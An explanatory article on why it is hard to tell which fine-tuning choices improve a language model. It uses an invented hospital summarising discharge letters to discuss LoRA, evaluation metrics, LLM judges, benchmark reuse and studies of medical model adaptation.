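# Why it is hard to tell which fine-tuning choices improve a language model, and what this means in high-stakes use

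## What is a fine-tuned language model, and in what sense is it a black box?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one of the likely ones. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are usually billions of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well. A fine-tuned model has been trained further on a smaller, chosen set of data to do a particular job better. The model before this further training is the base model, even if its developer had already trained it to follow instructions.

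Hospitals, law firms and banks fine-tune language models because a general model rarely writes in their format or uses their vocabulary as their own staff would. They can usually measure whether the fine-tuned model scores higher than the original, but they have much more trouble telling which of their choices raised the score, partly because there are so many.

### From records to training data

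An invented hospital wants a language model to summarise its discharge letters, which doctors write when a patient goes home. The letters run to several pages, and family doctors want half a page with the diagnosis, the treatment, the medicines and the follow-up. This is a high-stakes use, meaning one in which a wrong output can seriously harm a person's health, money, liberty or legal position. A summary that leaves out a blood thinner, for example, can put the patient back in hospital. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) reports a blinded comparison of 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Both reviewers trusted fewer of the machine-written summaries (85.3%) than of the physicians' (95.5%), even though the two sets had the same median score for quality.

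The hospital first picks a base model. It wants one with open weights, which anyone can download, so that patient records never leave the building. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* (2025), an account of a German-language project, lists typical criteria: the model had to fit the available graphics processors, understand German, handle medical terms and take in at least 4,000 tokens at once. More than one model usually meets such criteria. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate discharge summary generation using fine tuned large language models*, took three models through the whole process, using records of 6,214 patients from a thyroid surgery department in China.

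Developers next choose which records to train on, including which departments and years to draw from and whose letters to use. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) used records from three kinds of stay at a 500-bed Swiss hospital: planned chemotherapy, acute coronary syndrome and acute lower back pain. They trained a separate version of the model for each, on between 1,028 and 1,920 cases, after replacing names and other identifying details.

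Cleaning the data involves many small decisions. Li and colleagues corrected spelling, expanded acronyms and standardised terminology. When two records with the same timestamp disagreed, they kept both and labelled the conflict. They discarded any discharge summary that lacked more than half of its essential content. A sensible colleague might have made any of these decisions differently. Some decisions are tiny. For example, *Shimo Lab at "Discharge Me!"* (2024) deleted surplus line breaks from its example summaries out of concern that they would hinder learning.

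Hospital records also contain repeated text, because staff paste yesterday's note into today's. Li and colleagues removed the copies with MinHash, a method that finds near-duplicates by comparing short fingerprints of documents. Someone still has to decide how similar two documents must be before one is removed. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models, report that removing duplicates tends to improve performance on new text and reduce word-for-word memorisation, but that outright deletion can lose information. Their evidence comes mainly from the very large text collections used to train base models. In the invented hospital, a hundred near-identical letters about cataract operations may be redundant, or they may accurately reflect how often the hospital does these operations.

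Then the hospital needs target answers, the half-page summaries that the model should imitate. It can use summaries its doctors wrote in the past, as Li and colleagues did, or it can pay doctors to write new ones or have a larger model generate them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes how to generate them. The customer adjusts the prompt to a large model until its outputs pass the customer's tests, then trains a smaller model on the good ones. Old summaries carry over the omissions of busy doctors, and generated ones carry over the larger model's mistakes.

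Finally, the team formats each letter and its summary as one entry in a file, along with an instruction whose wording is another choice. The team then holds some entries back for testing. Li and colleagues trained on 4,349 cases and held back 932 for validation and 933 for the final test. Burn and colleagues used just ten cases per scenario to decide when to stop training.

### What training does to the weights

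Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) means training on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) expresses the objective as maximizing a sum over every token of every target answer. Each token contributes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, based on the input and the answer's earlier tokens. Suppose the next token in a target summary is the "50" of a 50-microgram dose. It contributes −1.61 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.2, and −0.69 if the probability is 0.5. The sum counts every token equally, whether it is part of a dose or a comma. For each batch of examples, the training program works out whether raising or lowering each trainable weight would increase the sum, then moves the weight slightly in that direction.

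Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced, needs far fewer computing resources. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is a correction to W, so the layer computes with W + BA.

A square matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. With rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in W. In general, according to *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), the count of numbers to train falls from d_in × d_out to r(d_in + d_out), where r is the rank and d_in and d_out are the widths of the layer's input and output. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to store for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Such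 savings let a hospital fine-tune a model itself. *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model* (2025) describes a radiation oncology team that needed a single workstation with 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, using QLoRA, a variant that also stores the frozen weights at lower precision.

Hu and colleagues start B at zero and fill A with random numbers, so BA is zero at first and training begins from exactly the base model. The seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, determines the numbers in A. According to Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job*, the same seed and settings should give the same result, with rare exceptions. A different seed gives a somewhat different model, and the resulting spread in scores is called run-to-run noise.

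When training ends, the hospital can add BA into W and keep only the sum. The model then runs no slower than it did before fine-tuning, and the effect of the 65,536 trained numbers is spread across all 16.8 million entries of W.

Someone also has to choose the training settings. The table lists the search ranges from *PLoRA* (2025), a paper on running many LoRA jobs at once, beside the values that Li and colleagues used. The settings include alpha, which scales the correction BA.

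| Setting | What it controls | Range in *PLoRA* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each change to the weights | 0.00002 to 0.0004 | 0.00002 |
| Batch size | Examples used per change | 1 to 32 | 64 |
| Rank r | Width of B and A | 8 to 128 | 64 |
| Alpha | Strength of the correction BA | r/4 to 4r | 16 (r/4) |

The hospital team's learning rate and alpha are at the very bottom of the ranges, and its batch size is outside them. This suggests that there is little agreement to guide a newcomer, not that the team's values are wrong.

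Two further kinds of training are optional. In preference training, doctors compare two summaries of the same letter and mark the better one, and training makes that summary more likely relative to the other. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has a setting called beta. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* explains that beta weights a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the one that training started from. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own summaries, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be an exact text match, a measure of similarity to a reference answer, a short program or another language model. Its design matters a great deal because, for example, a program that checks whether every drug named in the letter appears in the summary would also reward a summary that lists drugs the ward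 had stopped.

All of these choices together, from the base model to beta, make up the recipe.

### What remains hidden

After training, the hospital has a file containing every weight and can repeat every multiplication that led to a given summary, but nobody can tell from the numbers why the summary left out a drug. Gan and colleagues write that theory lags so far behind engineering that people must treat language models largely as black boxes. They attribute this to the models' scale and to behaviours that appear in large models but not in small ones. LoRA does not solve this problem, since 65,536 numbers are no easier to interpret than 16.8 million. Interpretability tools, which researchers use to look for meaningful patterns inside a model, partly help.

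Developers also often do not disclose what they trained the base model on, so the hospital usually cannot check whether the model has already seen text like its own letters, or the questions in a public medical test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose, found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of that fall may have come from the organisers making the disclosure criteria stricter that year. Open weights do not guarantee openness about data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's own website, gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, although both let anyone download their models. Alibaba makes Qwen2, the base model that did best for Li and colleagues.

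A hospital that pays a company to do the fine-tuning may see even less. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer can set the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter (the small set of trainable weights) and a multiplier on a "recommended" learning rate, but the document does not give that rate. The customer gets back an endpoint, which is an address to send text to. For OpenAI's service, *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) found no explanation of the learning-rate multiplier in the official documentation and could only assume that the company used LoRA. *FineTuneBench* (2024) had already noted that providers did not detail their methods. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, suspected from their results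 on GPT-4o-mini that OpenAI was adding safety moderation, either during training or when the model answered. If so, a customer who compares two fine-tuning recipes on that service is also measuring the effects of moderation that neither recipe includes.

Customers can avoid that last problem. Thinking Machines sells LoRA training on open-weight models and lets customers download the result, and a hospital that fine-tunes on its own workstation controls every setting. OpenAI is leaving this business. According to its *Deprecations* page, it closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027.

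### Explaining an answer and explaining a recipe

Suppose a hospital's model summarizes a letter and omits the patient's thyroid medicine. The reason for the omission lies in that particular model and letter, and a good enough instrument might find it.

The hospital's data team wants to know something different: whether the model would omit fewer medicines if the team had kept the near-duplicate letters. That question is about a second model, which nobody has trained, so even a perfect explanation of one bad summary would not answer it. The team could answer it without knowing how either model works inside, just as a drug trial can show that one treatment works better than another when the biology is poorly understood. The hospital needs the answer to this question about recipes to decide what to do differently next time.

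The direct way to answer it is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a recipe, retrains, and compares the results. But it is hard to change only one part. Fraser and colleagues point out that two datasets of different sizes, with the same batch size and the same number of passes, lead to different numbers of training steps. With 5,000 letters, batches of 50 and three passes, the hospital's model trains for 300 steps. Removing 1,000 duplicates reduces that to 240. If the score changes, the cause could be the missing duplicates or the shorter training. If the hospital keeps training at 300 steps, the model goes through the remaining letters 3.75 times instead of three.

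Published accounts from hospitals seldom get this far. Burn and colleagues fine-tuned only one of their three models, Mixtral 8×7B. Physicians gave its notes a median score of 33 out of 45, compared with 32 for the same model without fine-tuning but with four worked examples in its prompt. This is a fair comparison of fine-tuning with prompting on one model, and the difference was small. The fine-tuned model also outscored the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which was only prompted, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method.

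Li and colleagues compared LoRA with DoRA, a variant that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, on the same base models. They give only one score per configuration, so a reader cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the random seed. Their tables are also inconsistent. In one, Qwen2-7B after DoRA fine-tuning scores 0.391 for overlap of wording with the doctors' summaries and 0.866 for similarity of meaning. Another table gives the same two scores for a Qwen2-7B baseline labelled as not fine-tuned, and gives 0.451 and 0.923 for the DoRA version. The paper therefore gives no reliable figure for how much fine-tuning improved the model.

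## What do evaluation metrics show, and what do they miss?

A metric measures a model's behaviour as a number but doesn't explain it. The invented hospital can have its model summarise 300 letters held back from training and count the medicines the summaries leave out. This count is valid even if nobody understands the weights, and the hospital can use it to compare two models. But the hospital learns only about the failures it thought to count, on letters like those in its test.

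### Accuracy, precision and recall

Suppose the 300 letters name 1,000 drugs. Patients should keep taking 800 of them, which belong in the summaries. Doctors have stopped the other 200, which should be left out. The model decides whether to include each drug, and accuracy is the share of these decisions it gets right. Precision is the share of the drugs it included that belong in the summaries. Recall is the share of the 800 current drugs that it included. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

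The table compares two invented models. Physicians have marked an omission as dangerous if it could put the patient back in hospital.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Current drugs included | 790 | 760 |
| Current drugs left out | 10 | 40 |
| Dangerous omissions | 1 | 12 |
| Stopped drugs wrongly included | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Precision | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Recall | 98.8% | 95.0% |
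| F1 | 96.9% | 96.8% |

Models A and B have identical accuracy, and their F1 scores differ by a tenth of a point, but B makes twelve times as many dangerous omissions. Recall shows that B leaves out more drugs, but it counts a missed vitamin tablet the same as a missed blood thinner, so it would still be 95% if all 40 omissions were dangerous. Model A's errors can also cause harm, because a patient may keep taking a drug that was stopped. The hospital therefore has to decide which errors are dangerous and count those separately. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends that physicians list the dangerous errors for each case before they see any answers, and report them beside the total score, so that a high total cannot offset a dangerous error.

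An average can also hide differences that nobody thought to look for. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) automates the search for them by comparing the probabilities that two models give to each word in a large body of text, then grouping the words on which one model does better. It found specific differences, such as in predicting certain kinds of formatting, between models with almost the same average scores. A hospital using an open-weight model could run a similar comparison before and after fine-tuning to learn where the two versions differ, though not which training choice was responsible.

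### Comparing a summary with a reference

Most of a summary is free text, and the easiest way to score it is to compare it with a version that a doctor wrote. ROUGE, a family of text-overlap scores, counts shared words or word sequences. In its simplest form, it is the share of the doctor's words that also appear in the model's text. Suppose the doctor wrote "Stop apixaban before surgery", referring to a blood thinner. "Start apixaban before surgery" contains three of the four words and scores 0.75, although a patient who followed it could bleed badly. "Withhold the anticoagulant until after the operation" gives nearly the same advice as the doctor but scores zero. Scores for similarity of meaning, which compare numerical representations of the texts, are less affected by rewording. But "start" and "stop" can still have similar representations, because the two words appear in similar sentences.

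Overlap scores also use the doctor's version as the standard, even when it is wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A model gains no points for including a fact the doctor forgot, and it loses points under versions of ROUGE that penalise extra words.

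Answer keys for multiple-choice tests have similar problems. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong. One question refers to a figure missing from the dataset, and another has a typographical error that garbles the correct option. No independent clinician has reviewed the 107 questions, so some may be hard rather than faulty.

Calibration error measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The evaluator groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If the model is 95% confident in each of 100 drug entries and 80 are correct, the gap for that group is 15 points. A hospital can use confidence to decide which entries to send to a doctor, but only if the model is less confident in the entries it gets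 wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time and attaches 90% confidence to every entry has a calibration error of zero, yet its confidence doesn't show which entries need checking. Calibration error also misses any drug the model left out, because there is no entry to score.

### What a clean test proves about rare errors

Suppose the hospital checks 300 summaries and finds no dangerous omissions. The true rate of dangerous omissions could still be above zero, and we can calculate how high it could plausibly be.

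Call the true rate p. If the cases are independent, the chance of n clean summaries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 error-free cases, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 error-free cases, each checked by a person. The cases must also resemble those the model will be used on, since the hospital would learn little about the error rate for stroke patients' letters from 30,000 letters about cataract operations.

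Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that independent reviewers rated 99% of the actions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as clinically safe across 325 simulated tasks from a clinical inbox. If about three of those tasks were unsafe, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of unsafe tasks is about 2.4%. Even if none had been unsafe, the upper bound would have been about 0.9%, which allows for up to 270 unsafe tasks a year in a service that handles 30,000.

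### Rubrics and HealthBench

A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer and assigns points to each, and a grader decides which criteria an answer meets. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes its scoring. Each conversation has its own criteria, and errors carry negative points. A conversation's score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible positive points. The model's overall score is the average across conversations, with negative results raised to zero.

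On a 100-point rubric for a discharge summary, listing the patient's blood thinner might be worth 10 points. A summary that omits it but meets every other criterion gets 90%. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that such an omission should cap the score, however well the rest reads. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), three models met 87.5% to 100% of the criteria for format and style but only 28.5% to 44.8% of those for reasoning and safety. Fine-tuning readily teaches format, so a total score that combines both kinds of criteria can rise because the summaries have the right headings.

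According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports 48,000 criteria, covering accuracy, completeness, understanding of context, communication and instruction-following. A language model, GPT-4.1, does the grading.

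OpenAI reported a score of 67.2% for its 2025 reasoning model GPT-5, up from 32.0% for the older GPT-4o. The same model scored 46.2% on a harder subset and 95.7% on a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated. The 67.2% is the share of points the model earned on one particular set of criteria for a good answer, so it does not mean that a third of its answers were wrong. The hospital can use the score to compare models but not to estimate how often a patient would get bad advice.

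The successor, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026 and uses real chats between clinicians and models. It has 525 tasks, which OpenAI selected from 15,079 candidates with the help of 190 physicians, according to OpenMFM's review for clinicians, *HealthBench Professional* (2026). At least three physicians reviewed each task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 outperformed human doctors on the benchmark, even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. A more specialised benchmark, MentalHealthBench, followed in September. OpenAI worked on it with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, according to the company's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

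### How far to trust an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. Without one, few organisations could afford to grade thousands of answers against dozens of criteria. OpenAI tested its judge by having physicians grade the same material. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. They mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Two fine-tuned versions of the same model may well differ mainly in their borderline answers, for which physicians' grades provide no firm standard.

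GPT-4.1, used as a judge, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying criteria that an answer meets and one for identifying criteria that it does not. It is more informative than simple agreement here because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the average physician's agreement with colleagues in five of seven themes. GPT-4.1 is therefore about as good a judge as one more physician, and the physicians often disagree with each other.

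That result holds for one judge on one benchmark. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges on 6,853 criteria that physicians had already graded. GPT-5 marked criteria as met almost 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did, while the largest open models were too lenient. If a hospital switched judges between two versions of its model, the score could change greatly for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning. Even with the same judge throughout, some verdicts can change when answers are regraded. Hisada and colleagues, who adapted part of HealthBench to Japanese medicine, put this noise at 7.3% of verdicts.

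*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying vague rubrics to get LLM judges to agree, without using human grades, increased the judges' agreement with each other but not with people.

A rubric can also be clear and still miss a serious error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single medical errors in otherwise unchanged answers and graded both versions against the same rubric. The scores often stayed the same, in one case even when a dose was a hundred times too high. Clinicians checked a sample, and in about 80% of their reviews they concluded that the planted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the specific fact to check. When Farrow and colleagues removed such criteria from one set of rubrics, the share of difficult pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. For a discharge summary, "lists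 apixaban 5 mg twice daily" is a much better criterion than "the medication list is accurate", but someone has to write a criterion like that for every summary.

Omissions are harder still for LLM judges to detect. Fox and colleagues cite three published audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. They also built pairs of notes that differed in one fact and measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Across eight designs, judges did this 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, probably because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine.

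The judge did better when it first listed the facts that the transcript establishes and then looked for each one in the note. A single-prompt version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the complete ones. A more elaborate version caught 24.6% with 2.7% false alarms, so both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions.

Physicians seem not to have this blind spot. In a separate experiment that Fox and colleagues describe, reviewing physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. Expert review can also catch mistakes that no rubric anticipated. But experts disagree, and their reviews are expensive, which keeps the number of reviewed cases small, so the rule of three applies again.

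### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks record whether a model answered correctly on one try. A hospital that uses a model to summarize the same letter twice, or two letters that differ only in wording, wants a correct summary each time. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it is right four times in a row only 88.5% of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts come in families of four, each with one original question and three close variants. The team at Google tested 18 models with repeated tries. The five best were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they averaged 85.8% when the score required consistent success across repeated tries and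 variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter score, at 92.4%.

Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ran from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The models could usually do the task but could not be relied on to do it. These figures do not apply directly to discharge summaries, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five models had failed, which makes the test harder than a random sample of easy questions, and because 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images. A hospital can still use the method by summarising each test letter several times, with slight changes to the letter's wording, and reporting the share of letters for which every summary was safe.

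### What happens when a team reuses its test

Each time a team uses a test score to choose between two recipes, it fits its choices a little more closely to that test. Suppose the hospital trains 20 versions of its model, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and scores them on the same 300 letters. If the versions made their errors independently, the best would score about 93% on average by luck alone, and the team would mistake the difference for an improvement. Versions of one model share many of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. But it can grow as the team adjusts the winner and tests again on the same letters.

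This differs from contamination, in which test questions get into the training data. Here, information from the test reaches the model through the developers' decisions, even if the training data contains none of the test's text.

The standard protection is to choose between recipes using one set of held-back cases, then measure the chosen recipe once on another set. The thyroid surgery team in China divided its held-back cases this way. The division works only if nobody adjusts the recipe after seeing the final score. Nobody can enforce that with a public benchmark, which is one reason to keep questions private. Kelly and colleagues, for example, released only about 20% of theirs.

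The same problem is worse when a model is trained against a rubric, because training directly rewards whatever scores well on the rubric. For this reason, *Health-SCORE*, which used automatically generated criteria for training, graded the results with separate rubrics written by human experts.

A much-used test eventually stops being informative because once several recipes score near 100%, it can no longer rank them. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that in September 2026 a model from the company OpenEvidence got every question right on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams.

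### From scores to real work

Higher scores matter to a hospital only if they lead to better care, and the evidence that they do is thin and mostly indirect. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on tidy clinical cases and then on the same cases as patients tend to present them, with irrelevant detail, emotion and contradictions. On the tidy version of a task about clinical priorities, five of the seven models got 39 of 40 cases right. When irrelevant detail was added to other cases, a combined score for completeness, relevance and brevity ranged from 0.64 to 4.98. A hospital choosing by the tidy cases would have had no reason to prefer GPT-5 or DeepSeek over the other, but when a patient's account contradicted the clinical findings, GPT-5 abandoned 27.3% of its previously correct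 judgements and DeepSeek abandoned 5.9%.

Fox and colleagues also checked three commercial products that write notes from recorded consultations. Of 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, and two of the products documented physical examinations for telephone consultations. The products are deployed, but the consultations were a test set and the study did not relate the failures to benchmark scores.

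Outside medicine, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of model capabilities. Top benchmark scores were therefore not enough to meet that standard. The result is only indirect evidence about law firms or banks, because drafting a contract or assessing a loan takes different skills and can go wrong in different ways.

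None of these studies measured both benchmark scores and later outcomes for the people affected, so none directly tested the link between them. To test it, the invented hospital would have to introduce two versions of the model on comparable wards and count how many patients came back because of a medication error.

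## Does adapting a model to a specialist field improve it?

The hypothetical hospital needs to know whether its whole recipe helped before it asks which part did. It can find out with a matched comparison, which tests the adapted model and its base model on the same questions, with a prompt that suits each, so that any difference in score comes from the training.

The hospital might also consider starting from a public medical model instead of a general one, then fine-tuning it on its own letters. Developers have made many such models by continued pretraining, which means training a general model to predict more text, here mostly biomedical articles.

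### Ten medical models and their base models

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten medical language models, and two medical models that also take images, with the general models they were built from. Most of the medical models came from continued pretraining, and all date from 2023 or 2024. The models answered exam-style questions on medical knowledge and questions about clinical notes.

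The team chose a prompt for each model on each set of questions. They tested all 110 combinations of 11 prompt formats and 10 sets of three worked examples on separate validation questions, and kept the best. If a model's developer had recommended a format, the team used it and searched only over the examples.

The team then used bootstrapping to check whether a difference in accuracy could be due to the particular questions in the test. A program draws questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has a new test of the same size. It calculates the difference in accuracy on the new test, and repeats the whole process 10,000 times. The medical model wins if the middle 95% of the differences are all above zero, loses if they are all below zero, and ties otherwise.

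| Questions | Condition | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three worked examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | After fine-tuning on the task | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | No worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three worked examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
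| Clinical notes | After fine-tuning on the task | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

On clinical notes with three worked examples, the medical models won 8 of 30 comparisons and lost 17. The image models won 6.3% of their comparisons, with or without examples. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result in an earlier version of the study, which covered seven language models and only exam-style questions.

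For the fine-tuning rows, the team trained both models in each pair on the same task with LoRA. The medical models then never lost to the general models on medical-knowledge questions, but their average advantage was only 1.6 percentage points, and on clinical notes there was almost no difference. Both models in each pair did well on the notes, so the task-specific fine-tuning worked, but the medical models' earlier continued pretraining added little. On this evidence, the hospital could fine-tune a general model on its letters and get nearly the same results as with a medical one.

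Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models had probably already been trained on much of the same text. Most of the medical models were trained on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and the public text collections that developers use for general models often include PubMed too.

Two models can tie on a test even when one is better. Nine of the thirteen medical-knowledge sets have between 100 and 310 test questions. If two models disagree on a fifth of 135 questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 7.5 points either way, so the test would usually miss a real gain of five points. But small tests can't explain why losses outnumbered wins by more than three to one on these questions.

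The result for clinical notes with worked examples comes from only three sets of questions about short extracts, because full-length notes left no room in the prompt for examples. On full-length notes without examples, two of the medical models beat their base model by about 20 points or more, but that model had not been trained to follow instructions, which may have exaggerated the gap. Every question had a fixed answer, so the study did not test whether medical models write better summaries.

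### How a comparison can flatter the specialist model

Jeong and colleagues also repeated their tests, giving both models a prompt chosen to suit only the medical model. On medical-knowledge questions with three worked examples, Clinical-Camel-70B had previously won none of its comparisons and lost 36.4%. With the shared prompt, it won 54.5% and lost none. For one set of questions, the formats that worked best for each model were almost the same. Apart from the worked examples, the main difference was that one had asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, while the other had hash marks before it and a colon after it.

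Leaving out the significance test also distorts the result, because even tiny differences then count as wins or losses. Without the test, one image model's share of wins rose from 12.5% to 62.5%. When the team made both mistakes, the medical models' share of wins on medical-knowledge questions, with no examples in the prompt, rose from 9.0% (8 of 89 comparisons) to 74.2% (66 of 89). Both mistakes appear in the literature. Of the nine publications that introduced these medical models, none tested for significance and three did not compare the model with its base.

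Some comparisons use the wrong baseline. *HUKUKBERT* (2026) describes a small model for Turkish law that filled in missing words in court decisions correctly 84.4% of the time, against 68.1% for a general Turkish model. The paper treats this as proof that more general text cannot replace legal training. But the two models also split text into tokens differently, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the legal text alone. In *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025), several small medical models assigned diagnosis codes more accurately than ChatGPT. That result could help a hospital choose between them, but none of the medical models was built from ChatGPT, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of the medical training.

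When a scoring program accepts only one answer format, fine-tuning can also raise a model's score just by teaching it that format. Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, fine-tuned small models on questions about Bangladeshi law, which taught them to end with a line in a fixed format. One fine-tuned model gained 50 points on bar exam questions when the program accepted only that line. When the team instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters, the gain was 3 points.

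Khaybullina (2026), in *FinVector-Market-4B*, found the same problem in finance. The base model, Qwen3.5-4B, went from 0% to 91.3% valid outputs without any further training once the prompt described the required structure.

Strict scoring can also understate a specialist model's ability. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the models to outputting only an answer letter, the share of comparisons the medical models lost on medical-knowledge questions without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%. Some of the apparent loss of medical ability was therefore a failure to answer in the expected form. Even with this restriction, the medical models were not clearly better, since they won only 16.9% of comparisons.

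### Newer medical models

Developers have improved their methods since 2024, and the best evidence in favour of specialist models is more recent. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, including six recent medical models, on 30 medical benchmarks. It ranked them by win rate, which reflects how often a model beats the others. On the benchmarks with checkable answers, Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502 and its base model 0.461. The 4-billion-weight version scored 0.378, against 0.321 for its base. These gains held across most of the benchmarks.

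The other pairs are less convincing. Baichuan-M2 beat its base model, but only Baichuan-M2 writes out its reasoning before answering, as Warner and colleagues point out. The larger Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its base on questions with checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603) and above it on open-ended tasks graded by LLM judges (0.568 against 0.516). For AntAngelMed, the paper reports a gain of 0.035 in one place, but its scores elsewhere imply a gain of 0.002. Warner and colleagues also chose one prompt per benchmark for all models, so some of the gains could come from the prompt suiting one model better than another.

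Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, compared 13 small medical models with their base models on existing benchmarks, mostly exam-style, and on decisions drawn from real hospital records. In the hospital-record test, the models saw a patient's diagnoses and history and chose the missing medicines or the right procedures from eight options. Twelve of the 13 medical models beat their base models on the existing benchmarks. MedGemma 4B averaged 51.6% accuracy on those benchmarks, up from its base model's 44.0%. On the hospital records, it scored 26.9% and its base model 37.1%, so a hospital that chose between them by benchmark scores would have picked the worse model for this task.

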